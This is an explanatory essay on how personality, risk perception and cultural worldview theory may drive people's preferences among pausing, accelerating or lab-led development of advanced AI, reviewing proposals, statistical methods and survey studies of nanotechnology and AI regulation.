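# Temperament, risk perception and cultural worldview as drivers of AI strategy preferences

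## Traits, worldviews, beliefs and preferences about AI strategy

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. Researchers began studying it seriously in the 1960s, when engineers and the public disagreed sharply about the safety of nuclear power. Psychologists have looked for the causes of such disagreements in feelings and personality, while anthropologists and political scientists have looked at people's ideas of how society should run. The same explanations are now proposed for disagreements over whether to stop developing advanced AI, speed it up or leave the leading companies to manage it.

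Two people can both think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI ends in catastrophe, yet one may want a halt while the other wants to go faster. They might disagree because of another belief about AI, or because of traits or worldviews they had long before they heard of it. How much of the dispute over AI strategy comes from these personal differences?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at a 2026 conference. (Superintelligence is AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) They point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely, but grant that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would cost industry a good deal.

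The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the same 1-in-10 objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and reaches a different conclusion. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who will die without risky surgery. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once with a risk *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent, which is far above the 10 per cent in the objection.

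Bostrom's argument only partly supports the accelerationists, though. When he assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time, he often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also counts only the interests of people alive today, and he appears to have written, in a reply under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that this isn't the stance he would endorse all things considered.

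Two people who share the 10 per cent estimate can still disagree about how fast safety research is moving, whether China would honour a treaty, or how much good the technology would do. These beliefs can also affect which strategy they prefer. In Bostrom's model, for example, the longest waits come from fairly slow safety progress, while very fast or very slow progress favours an earlier launch. Researchers can therefore attribute the rest of the gap to temperament only if they compare people who agree on much more than one probability.

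### Three families of strategy

A pause is a deliberate halt or marked slowing of work on the most capable AI models, usually enforced by governments. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October 2025, is a clear example of a call for one. Hardin (2026) gives the wording in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". They include Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon, who presumably signed for different reasons.

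Proposals in this family vary widely. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, for decades if necessary. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September 2026 goes further in one respect, since it would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

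Acceleration means developing AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. The obvious example is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Its first heading is "Accelerate AI Innovation", and the first item under it is removing red tape and onerous regulation. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) describes the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants, for the sake of global competition. That reason is compatible with almost any view of the danger. A person can back acceleration because the risk looks small or because losing to China looks worse.

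In a lab-led plan, the leading AI companies keep developing AI and manage its dangers largely themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and proposes shared safety standards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and evolving limits would be set on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

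The families overlap. On the same day, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, announced that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by at least six weeks and asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His position combines a lab-led plan with an element of the pause family. Amodei has also put the chance of things going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, as Scher and colleagues note, so the 10 per cent estimate also has support among people who build the systems. Executives have commercial reasons for what they publish, so their essays are better evidence of what the options are than of anyone's temperament.

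### Telling traits from beliefs

Arguments about AI tend to run four different things together. The sample questions below are only illustrations.

| | What it is | A question that gets at it |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | A psychological characteristic that differs between people and stays fairly stable over years | Do you generally expect things to turn out well? |
| Cultural worldview | A settled view of how society should be ordered, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian | Does government interfere too much in people's lives? |
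| Empirical belief | A claim about how the world is or will be | How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe this century? |
| Strategy preference | The broad course for advanced AI that a person favours: pause, acceleration or a lab-led plan | Should governments halt the development of more capable AI? |

None of the sample questions in the first two rows mentions AI, because a researcher who measures "optimism" by asking whether AI will benefit humanity learns almost nothing from finding that optimists like AI.

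Some common measures fall into more than one of these categories. Perceived risk, or how dangerous a person judges something to be, is part estimate and part feeling, and a respondent who ticks "very dangerous" may be reporting either. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. They also explain that a "construct" in social science is an abstract characteristic that nobody can observe directly, so researchers measure it through specific questions. To measure trust, for example, a survey might ask about confidence in another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Answers to these questions can differ, since plenty of people would call an AI company competent without calling it honest.

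A general attitude to AI differs from a preference about AI strategy. Someone who finds chatbots irritating can still oppose a treaty restricting AI, and someone who uses AI heavily at work can want to stop development of the next generation. Surveys measure attitudes far more often than strategy preferences, and a trait that predicts one may not predict the other.

A person's preference can also conflict with their temperament. Altman wrote of his proposed limits on superintelligence, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, "It is not a natural position for me to be excited about". He said that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more. Taken at face value, his considered view favors limits despite his disposition toward acceleration.

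### Four routes from trait to preference

A trait can shape a preference about AI strategy by changing the beliefs behind it. After reading the same reports of AI systems misbehaving, an anxious person might conclude that catastrophe is 30 per cent likely and a calm person that it is 3 per cent likely. Each then picks a strategy that is sensible given their estimate. Cultural cognition, the idea that people form beliefs about danger that fit their worldview, describes a version of this process. If traits affected preferences only in this way, they couldn't explain why two people who share all the relevant beliefs still prefer different strategies.

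Traits can also affect strategy preferences by changing how much weight a person gives to bad or uncertain outcomes, even if their probability estimates stay the same. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. One way to model such caution is to value *L* years of life at *L* raised to the power 1 − γ, where a higher γ (gamma) means that each extra year adds less value. If γ is zero, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between launching now and never launching is the 97 per cent given above. Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value of γ from health economics. The long life is then worth about 14 times as much as the short one, which lowers the limit to about 93 per cent. Lowering it to 10 per cent requires a γ of roughly 0.97.

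So caution can reverse the choice even when the risk stays the same, but in this model it takes a great deal of caution. In Bostrom's fuller models, where waiting makes AI safer, a typical level of caution lengthens the best delay somewhat. Someone who flatly refuses a 10 per cent risk is probably counting something the calculation leaves out, most likely future generations. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be worthwhile on a view that counts them. Counting them is a moral commitment, which may or may not be related to temperament.

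The direction of a trait's effect on AI strategy preferences is not always easy to predict. In Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future favours a later launch if AI only extends life, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger is still near. If life after AI is also sufficiently better than life now, the same impatience favours an earlier launch. Uncertainty about the probabilities makes prediction harder, since the odds are unknown for both building and waiting.

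Preferences about AI strategy also depend on whom people trust, because every strategy gives someone power. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would involve intelligence agencies in locating AI chips and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. They concede that this opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course could leave perhaps one to ten individuals in control of superintelligence. Readers who distrust governments will give more weight to the concession than those who mainly distrust technology companies, even if they agree about how the AI would behave. A lab-led plan requires trust that companies will keep their commitments when it costs them money.

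Institutional trust is hard to classify because it is partly a general disposition to give organisations the benefit of the doubt and partly a belief about what particular organisations have done. People revise the belief when a company breaks a promise, but the disposition presumably changes more slowly.

Finally, temperament affects strategy preferences through the company people keep. It influences which jobs, friends and online forums a person ends up with, which supply arguments, vocabulary and a sense of which positions are respectable. For example, a student who enjoys long abstract arguments might join a forum to have them, find that most members favour a pause, and favour one herself two years later. Her taste for argument would have led to her preference, though it has no bearing on whether a pause is wise, and a forum with the opposite consensus might have made her an accelerationist.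 This effect is difficult to study because of self-selection. People sort themselves into groups by the traits or beliefs they already hold, so a newcomer may have agreed with the group before she arrived.

A single trait can also affect a person's strategy preferences in opposing ways. A gloomy temperament might increase someone's support for a pause by raising their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but reduce it by lowering their trust in any government that would have to enforce the pause. The overall correlation between gloom and support for a pause could then be near zero even if both effects were strong.

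### Reading the statistics

Research on these routes often uses three statistical terms. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a survey measures support for a pause from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a respondent from the average.

A standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay fixed. If anxiety has a coefficient of 0.30 and support for a pause has a standard deviation of 20 points, people one standard deviation more anxious than others of the same age and education average 0.30 × 20 = 6 points higher in support. Standardising allows comparison of predictors measured in different units, such as an anxiety scale and a probability, but it makes the coefficient depend on how varied the sample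 is. The same effect per point of anxiety would give a smaller coefficient among AI researchers with similar temperaments than in the general public.

Variance explained, or R squared, is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so if support for a policy has a standard deviation of 20 points, its variance is 400. If researchers predict each person's support from a set of traits and the variance of their errors is 360, the traits explain 40 parts in 400, or 10 per cent. This improves predictions about an individual only slightly, since the typical error falls from 20 points to about 19, but it can still matter for a large population. When traits and beliefs overlap, they share some of the variance they explain, and the order in which an analyst enters them can change how much is attributed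 to each.

Mediation is one variable affecting another through a third, as when a trait changes a belief and the belief changes a preference. Suppose that one standard deviation more anxiety goes with a catastrophe estimate 0.5 standard deviations higher, and that, among equally anxious people, an estimate one standard deviation higher goes with 0.4 standard deviations more support for a pause. The path through the belief is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the total association between anxiety and support is 0.30, the remaining 0.10 is called the direct effect. That name can mislead, because the remainder could reflect the weight people put on bad outcomes, their trust, or a belief the survey didn't measure. It can also come from measurement error, since a single crude question about probability captures a person's beliefs poorly, and the part it misses can be wrongly attributed to the trait.

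### Why a correlation leaves the cause open

That arithmetic works equally well if the causes run the other way. A person who comes to favour a pause, perhaps because friends do, may start to give higher odds of catastrophe to match that position. Reading about extinction for a year may make someone more anxious. In each case, a survey taken on a single day would show anxiety, high estimates and support for a pause going together, and a mediation analysis would still divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

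Two things can also be correlated without either causing the other, because a third causes both. A person's upbringing, for example, might encourage both deference to authority and unease about new machines.

Surveying only some kinds of people can produce a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose people join an AI safety group either because they are anxious by nature or because they have concluded that the risk is high, and that the two are unrelated in the wider population. Members who aren't especially anxious will mostly have joined because they concluded that the risk is high, so anxiety and high risk estimates will look negatively related within the group. A researcher who surveyed only the group might report that calm people see more danger, which would be false of people in general.

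If researchers measure a trait years before a person has any opinion on AI, the opinion can't have affected the measurement, though upbringing could still have shaped both. Researchers can test the link from belief to preference fairly directly by giving randomly chosen people a new argument about risk and seeing whether their preferred strategy changes. They can't assign temperament at random, so evidence for the link from trait to belief will mostly have to come from comparing people who already differ, which makes it hard to rule out other causes.

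## How cultural worldviews shape judgements of technological risk

Much of the survey research on disagreements about dangerous technologies compares people by cultural worldview, an idea from anthropology. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that a society's beliefs about danger help keep its members in their social roles. *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018) retells her example of the Hima of Uganda, who believed that contact with women would make their cattle ill. Only men herded cattle, and the belief gave everyone a reason to keep women out of that work.

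Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this argument to modern disputes over pollution and nuclear power in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who later developed his own version of their theory, writes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that it rests on two claims. The first is that particular beliefs about danger support particular ways of organising society, because calling an activity dangerous gives people grounds to restrict it and to blame whoever does it. The second is that people drift towards the beliefs that support the way of life they prefer. On this view, a dispute over whether a reactor is safe is partly about who should be in charge.

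### Grid, group and the four ways of life

Douglas classified societies on two dimensions, grid and group. Grid is the extent to which rank and role determine what a person may do. In a high-grid society, the jobs people can hold and the people they must obey depend on their sex, age, family or office. In a low-grid society, people deal with one another as equals and work out their roles as they go. Group is the extent to which people's lives are tied to a collective. Members of a strong group depend on one another and distinguish clearly between themselves and outsiders, while people in a weak group rely on themselves and come and go as they like.

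Combining the two dimensions gives four ways of life. The last column below contains statements from the survey scales that Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, later built to measure them.

| Way of life | Grid and group | Typical fears | A statement its supporters should agree with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High grid, strong group | Crime, civil unrest, moral decline | "There is very little discipline in today's youth." |
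| Egalitarianism | Low grid, strong group | Nuclear power, genetic engineering, pollution | "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today." |
| Individualism | Low grid, weak group | Overregulation, war | "I support less government regulation of business." |
| Fatalism | High grid, weak group | No consistent pattern | "Cooperating with others rarely works." |

Hierarchists fear disorder because it threatens the ranks they believe in. But they should be fairly calm about industrial hazards, because calling a technology dangerous implies that the officials and experts in charge of it have failed. Egalitarians see commerce as a source of inequality, so they readily believe that it also pollutes rivers. Individualists resist that claim because accepting it would invite restrictions on markets, but they worry about war, which disrupts trade and gives the state more power. Fatalists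 think luck governs most of what happens and have no preferred social order to defend.

The implications for AI aren't obvious. An individualist should dislike a government-enforced halt to AI development, and an egalitarian should dislike a few companies growing rich by automating other people's jobs. A hierarchist might trust the experts who run the technology or might see it as a threat to every established authority, and the theory alone isn't enough to predict which.

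### From anthropology to survey questions

Douglas was describing societies and institutions, and Dake applied the idea to individuals. He built scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism from the questions on political attitudes in two opinion surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents that were not designed for this purpose. He later added a scale for fatalism.

In his 1991 study, respondents also rated their concern about 36 social issues. Lord reports that, as the theory predicted, hierarchists worried more about declining morals, egalitarians about nuclear energy and individualists about federal overregulation. Concern was also more strongly associated with worldview than with personality or political orientation. Some of these results seem predictable without a theory of culture, however. A person who agrees with "I support less government regulation of business" will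 naturally worry about overregulation. The nuclear result is more interesting because none of the egalitarian statements mentions nuclear power, although one does express a complaint about "technological growth".

Later researchers found two faults in Dake's scales. Answers to the items within a scale were often only weakly related. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1, with 0.7 a common minimum. Many respondents also scored high on scales that should conflict, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism. Kahan argues that this makes the theory untestable, since it can't predict which dangers a person with two opposed worldviews will notice.

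To fix this, he replaced the four scales with two. One runs from individualism ("The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives") to communitarianism ("It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met"). The other runs from hierarchy ("We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country") to egalitarianism ("Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal"). Respondents say how far they agree with each statement. Agreeing with a statement at one end of a scale moves a person away from the other end, so nobody can score high on both, and the two scores together place each respondent at a single point on a map.

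In general samples of Americans, both scales consistently have an alpha above 0.7. A shorter version with six statements per scale had alphas of 0.76 for individualism and 0.84 for hierarchy.

Kahan's map replaces the fatalists in one corner with hierarchical individualists, who favour both traditional social ranks and free markets. This change has improved predictions, though theorists loyal to Douglas might object to it. Lord cites several studies in which hierarchical individualists saw less risk in climate change than anyone else, whereas scores on Dake's fatalism scale were unrelated to perceived climate risk. The widest disagreements are usually between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, who are at opposite corners of the map.

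### How a worldview could change a belief

The anthropologist Åsa Boholm objected that Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation is circular. They say that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs support a way of life, but they don't explain how any individual comes to hold them. It is unclear, for example, how a busy person with no interest in chemistry would work out which view of a pesticide suits an egalitarian society.

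Kahan argues that ordinary psychological processes link people's worldviews to their judgements of risk, and he calls this cultural cognition. One such process is protecting one's standing in a group. People get friendship, help and self-respect from those who share their outlook. Once a group treats a position on some risk as a sign of membership, a member who rejects it may lose some of these benefits. Being wrong about the risk usually does the member no harm, since one person's opinion of climate change doesn't alter the climate. So the member has a good reason, though seldom a conscious one, to believe what the others believe.

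Lord's example is the American dispute over vaccinating girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. Conservative commentators typically argued that the vaccine would encourage unprotected sex, while liberal ones stressed its benefits to public health. Supporting or opposing the vaccine then became a sign of allegiance. Hierarchical individualists came to see the most risk in it and egalitarian communitarians the least, the reverse of their positions on climate change. This reversal means the scales can't simply be measuring how easily someone is frightened.

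People also tend to read new evidence as support for the views they already hold. They pay more attention to evidence that suits them, find faults in evidence that doesn't, and finish a balanced article more convinced than before. Lord's main evidence for this is the nanotechnology experiment below.

Worldview also affects whom people count as an expert. In one of Kahan's experiments, participants were much more willing to call a scientist with excellent credentials an expert if he took the position their cultural group favours. In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reported experiments in which some 1,600 American adults tended to believe information about nanotechnology when its source appeared to share their values, whatever the information was. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians can both sincerely say that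 they are following the science, since they give different estimates of how many climate scientists believe that the climate is changing. Their estimates may differ because each group notices and remembers the experts it agrees with.

In 2017, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues studied how a danger comes to worry one cultural group more than another, using the Zika virus, which was then new to most Americans. Hierarchical individualists rated the virus riskier than egalitarian communitarians did when a text linked its spread to immigration, and the order reversed when the text linked it to climate change. The researchers think that feelings about immigration and climate change carried over to the virus. If they are right, the first widely heard arguments about a technology can affect who comes to fear it, perhaps for a long time.

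### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, offered a good test in 2006 because few people had already formed an opinion about it. In some polls, 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Those who had heard more tended to like it, and several researchers inferred that the rest of the public would too as they learned about it.

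In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this inference on a nationally weighted sample of 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs in random order. One listed possible benefits, including stronger materials, faster computers, cheaper energy and new treatments for disease. The other listed possible risks: harm to people who breathe in some nanomaterials, damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices that threaten privacy and national security.

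Everyone then chose one of four answers, ranging from the risks greatly outweighing the benefits to the benefits greatly outweighing the risks. Earlier surveys had asked the same people this kind of question before and after they read something, and some people may have changed their answers to look open-minded. Using separate groups avoided that problem.

Kahan and colleagues found no support for the idea that people who read the extra paragraphs would be more favourable to nanotechnology on average because they were more familiar with it. Judgements divided along cultural lines among people who read the balanced information, but not among those who saw only the definition. In a research brief published by Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), Kahan reports that, compared with people who hadn't read the information, individualistic and hierarchical readers saw the benefits as larger than the risks,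 while egalitarian and communitarian readers saw the risks as larger. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology*.

The team also explained why earlier polls had found more support for nanotechnology among people who knew about it. People with hierarchical and individualistic values were more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology and to approve of it, apparently because their outlook led them both to read about new technology and to like it. Pollsters who concluded that the reading led to the approval were "confusing cause with effect", as Kahan put it in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008). A finding that people who know more about AI are keener on it could be misread in the same way.

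This is probably the closest precedent for how the public will react as it learns about proposals for advanced AI, but it is imperfect. Many people now use AI every day, while few in 2006 would have said they used nanotechnology that often. The participants also gave only a general verdict on risks and benefits, and were not asked whether governments should halt the research.

That verdict mixes beliefs with values. Two readers could believe every word of both paragraphs and still answer differently because one cares more about privacy and the other about curing disease, so the split could arise without anyone misreading the evidence. The definition alone may also have given people nothing to apply their values to. Once they learned that nanotechnology was an industry with possible environmental hazards, they may have judged it as they judge other industries. That would be a fairly reasonable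 way to form a first impression, and calling it "biased" seems too harsh.

The size of the split is uncertain too. If the 350 readers were spread evenly over the four corners of Kahan's map, each corner would have fewer than 90 people, and a percentage from a group that small can easily be 10 points off by chance. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that gut reactions explained more of the variance in people's judgements than any other influence, including values, so much of any effect worldview has may come through feelings.

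### Does reasoning skill make it worse?

In a 2012 report on a national survey of Americans, Kahan, Peters and colleagues found that the gap in worry about climate change between people with opposed worldviews was wider among respondents with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. These respondents weren't more worried overall. The result counts against the explanation that people divide over a risk because they misunderstand the evidence, since the gap should then be narrower among those with more knowledge and skill. Kahan interprets the result as able people using their ability to defend their group's position. But a survey can't show that, because able people may also read more about politics and know better what their side is supposed to think.

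A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking participants to interpret a small table of made-up results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. This became one of the best-known findings in the field, but it has not held up consistently. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported in 2023 no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. People may still favour evidence that suits their views, but it is now doubtful that clever people do so more, and it would be rash to use that claim to explain why well-informed people disagree about AI.

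### How much worldviews explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticised the programme because its correlations, even when statistically significant, were in his view too small to matter. When he repeated Dake's analysis in the United States, worldviews explained on average only 3.4 per cent of the variance in people's concerns. With a British adaptation of the scales, they explained about 5 per cent. Even at 5 per cent, knowing a person's worldview would reduce the typical error in guessing their level of concern by less than 3 per cent.

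A 2014 meta-analysis by Xue and colleagues found similar figures. Across 17 studies that used Dake's scales or variants of them, the average correlation with perceived environmental risk was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. Squaring these correlations shows that, by itself, egalitarianism explains 4 per cent of the variance in perceived risk, individualism just under 2 per cent and hierarchy less than 1 per cent.

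Defenders can say that poor scales hide real effects, because random measurement error weakens correlations. If the egalitarianism scale had an alpha of only 0.5, a true correlation of about 0.28 would show up as 0.20. Even then, egalitarianism would explain only 8 per cent of the variance. Averaging over many hazards may also hide larger effects on the few that people fight about. Nobody expects egalitarians and individualists to disagree about house fires as they do about climate change, and AI could resemble either hazard.

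Lord defends worldviews on different grounds. Some critics recommend replacing them with broader values, such as concern for the natural world, which predict environmental fears better. He finds that unsurprising, because caring about nature and worrying about pollution are nearly the same thing. Views on equality or the role of government are less closely related to pollution, so it is more informative when they predict worry about it, even weakly. This is a good reason to study worldviews, but it doesn't show that they have a large effect on how people see risks.

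### Is it just politics?

The statements in Kahan's scales are noticeably political, such as "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." A researcher who used this statement to predict opposition to regulating AI would be using one attitude to regulation to predict another. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that cultural cognition researchers define culture by the shared values of groups, and then sometimes define the groups by their politics.

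Kahan replies in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) that the statements are only indicators of an underlying disposition, much as test questions are of an aptitude. That explains why a political statement can belong in the scale, but it doesn't show that the disposition differs from political ideology.

The better defence of worldview scales is that two dimensions can separate people whom a single dimension would lump together. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 1* notes that hierarchy and individualism cut across each other. A traditionalist who wants a generous welfare state and a libertarian who wants full equality between the sexes might both call themselves moderates, yet they sit at opposite corners of Kahan's map. Lord surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,533 British people, and his worldview scales still broadly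 predicted perceived risks in the expected directions after he controlled for left-right ideology. Worldviews and ideology therefore overlap but are not identical, and a study of AI attitudes that measured only worldview could easily attribute the effects of party to worldview.

### Outside the United States

Lord wrote new scales because the American ones perform less well in Britain. He started with a large pool of statements, tested them in interviews and a pilot survey, and kept nine for hierarchy and six for individualism. Older European results are mixed. Dake's scales produced roughly the expected pattern in Britain. In a national survey in France, egalitarians and hierarchists again had the expected fears, but individualism correlated significantly with fear of only one of 13 hazards, crime in cities.

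The theory does worse in East Asia. For *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (2024), Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues gave the same 12 statements, three for each of Douglas's ways of life, to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. The hierarchy statements had an alpha of 0.68 in Arkansas but 0.36 in Seoul, where agreement with one was only weakly related to agreement with the others. In Arkansas, the worldviews together with age, sex, education and income explained about 12 per cent of the variance in how fragile people thought nature was and 23 per cent of the variance in political ideology. In Seoul, the figures were 3 and 5 per cent.

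Concern about the environment doesn't fit the same pattern. The model explained slightly more of the variance in Seoul (15 per cent) than in Arkansas (13 per cent), but some of the relationships were reversed. Individualists in Arkansas were less concerned than other people, as the theory predicts, but in Seoul both individualists and hierarchists were more concerned. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the theory works equally well in both places.

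Researchers have had similar trouble with Kahan's scales. In Japan, South Korea and Mexico, the individualism scale has had an alpha below 0.6, and in a Chinese sample neither his scales nor Dake's fitted the answers acceptably. One defence of the theory is that Kahan wrote his statements with American disputes in mind, so they fail to capture the worldviews of Koreans and Chinese people. Researchers have since built revised scales for China, which give this defence some support. But a theory that needs new questions in each country is harder to refute, and findings about Americans are a poor guide to how worldview affects opinion on AI in China or South Korea.

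### Does worldview cause the judgement?

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. The nanotechnology experiment assigned information at random and the Zika experiment assigned a framing, but neither assigned worldviews. The results show that people with different worldviews respond differently to the same text. Their party or religion could explain the difference, or an early fear could have shaped their worldview.

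To settle the matter, a researcher would have to change people's worldviews and see whether their fears changed too, which Lord tried to do. He reminded participants of their own death, which some psychologists think makes people cling to whatever values are on their minds, and then had them read a text promoting equality. A small pilot suggested that this made people more egalitarian, but the main experiment, with 594 participants, did not find this effect. Scores on hierarchy and individualism were the same in both groups, and perceived risks were the same for nearly every hazard.

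This null result is almost no evidence about whether worldviews cause risk judgements, because participants' worldviews did not change. It may be some evidence that worldviews are stable. Lord mentions a long-term study in which Kohn and Schooler found that people's jobs gradually changed their values as they carried lessons from work into the rest of life. If it takes years of employment to change someone's idea of a good society, a few paragraphs in an online survey were unlikely to do it.

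## Cultural worldview, party and support for AI regulation

Kahan's theory doesn't settle which side an egalitarian or a hierarchist should take on AI, so researchers have had to ask people. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues ran two online surveys in April and May 2021. One covered 3,524 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The other covered 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programmes. The researchers call these students "experts", which slightly overstates their expertise. Most students in the programmes already had full-time technical jobs, but only about 12 per cent of those surveyed worked directly in AI.

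Before any mention of AI, respondents rated 16 statements, four on each of four subjects, so that their opinions about AI wouldn't influence their answers. Only two of the subjects, individualism and egalitarianism, are worldviews in Kahan's sense, and the statements on them came from his scales. The other two were general risk aversion (reluctance to take risks in everyday life) and techno-scepticism (unease about new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it). One techno-sceptical statement was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Techno-scepticism is already an attitude to technology, so it would be unsurprising if it predicted dislike of AI.

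Respondents then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and helping to run warehouses. They rated how much AI would benefit them personally and how much it would benefit society. They also said whether they supported its use, wanted it carefully managed, and wanted the government to regulate it. Separating management from regulation was sensible, because a person can want careful management without trusting the government to provide it. Wanting careful management but not government regulation is the closest the survey came to a preference for a lab-led plan, and no question concerned a halt to development. Respondents then answered the same five questions about six specific uses of AI, including predictive policing, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

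The researchers analysed the answers with a path model, a set of linked regression equations. In the model, demographic characteristics and the four cultural measures affect how much benefit people see in AI, and all of these affect support for its use, management and regulation. Perceived benefit is therefore a mediator, but the researchers assumed the direction of each path. They argue that AI was too small a part of public debate in 2021 to have changed anyone's worldview, which seems right. It is less clear that perceived benefit comes before support, since people who already like a technology may overstate its benefits.

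### Liking AI and wanting it regulated

Americans who saw more benefit in AI were much more likely to support its use, but perceived benefit was far less strongly related to whether they wanted careful management or government regulation. Perceived benefit mediated about half of the combined effect of demographics and cultural measures on support for use, but a much smaller share of their effect on support for regulation.

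The full model explained 47 per cent of the variance in support for using AI and 20 per cent of the variance in support for regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say the first figure calls for some caution. Without the paths from the four cultural measures, the figure for regulation drops to 8 per cent. Political orientation and individualism were among the characteristics most closely related to support for regulation, which suggests that people were mainly applying their general views on government to a new subject.

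Older and more conservative Americans saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to support its use, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. People with high incomes, people in cities and people in analytical jobs expected to gain more from AI and were more likely to want it regulated. Researchers who measure only how worried people are about AI could therefore easily misjudge who would support legal restrictions on it, let alone a pause.

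### Why egalitarians and cautious people were keener

The table below shows whether members of the public who scored higher on each cultural measure leaned toward or against using AI. It also shows the difference between the students' and the public's average scores, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

| Measure | Higher scorers' support for using AI | Students compared with the public |
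|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Higher | 0.53 lower |
| Egalitarianism | Higher | 0.26 higher |
| General risk aversion | Higher | 0.27 lower |
| Techno-scepticism | Lower | 0.51 lower |

The results for individualism and techno-scepticism match research on other technologies. The results for egalitarians and cautious people reverse the usual pattern, in which both groups are more suspicious of new technology, as egalitarians were of nanotechnology.

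To explain the egalitarianism result, the researchers suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, a job applicant who thinks a human manager would discriminate against her might prefer that a computer read her application. The researchers offer this only as a possibility, and note that the public would then disagree with the many AI developers who consider bias in automated decisions a serious problem. From the risk aversion result, they infer that a general dislike of risk is largely separate from a dislike of technology.

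Another possible explanation is that the survey was too early. It took place in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and the definition respondents read consisted mostly of useful, rather dull applications. Those examples gave egalitarians little reason to think of a few companies gaining enormous power. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also read that automation might increase unemployment and inequality, and egalitarians among the public still tended to be more supportive of AI that automates work.

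The positive sign for risk aversion may also depend on what the model controls for. Cautious members of the public tended to be techno-sceptical as well, but the path model compares people who are equally techno-sceptical. Among such people, the more cautious might well welcome a machine that finds tumours early or prevents car crashes. The result doesn't show that cautious people in general are keen on AI.

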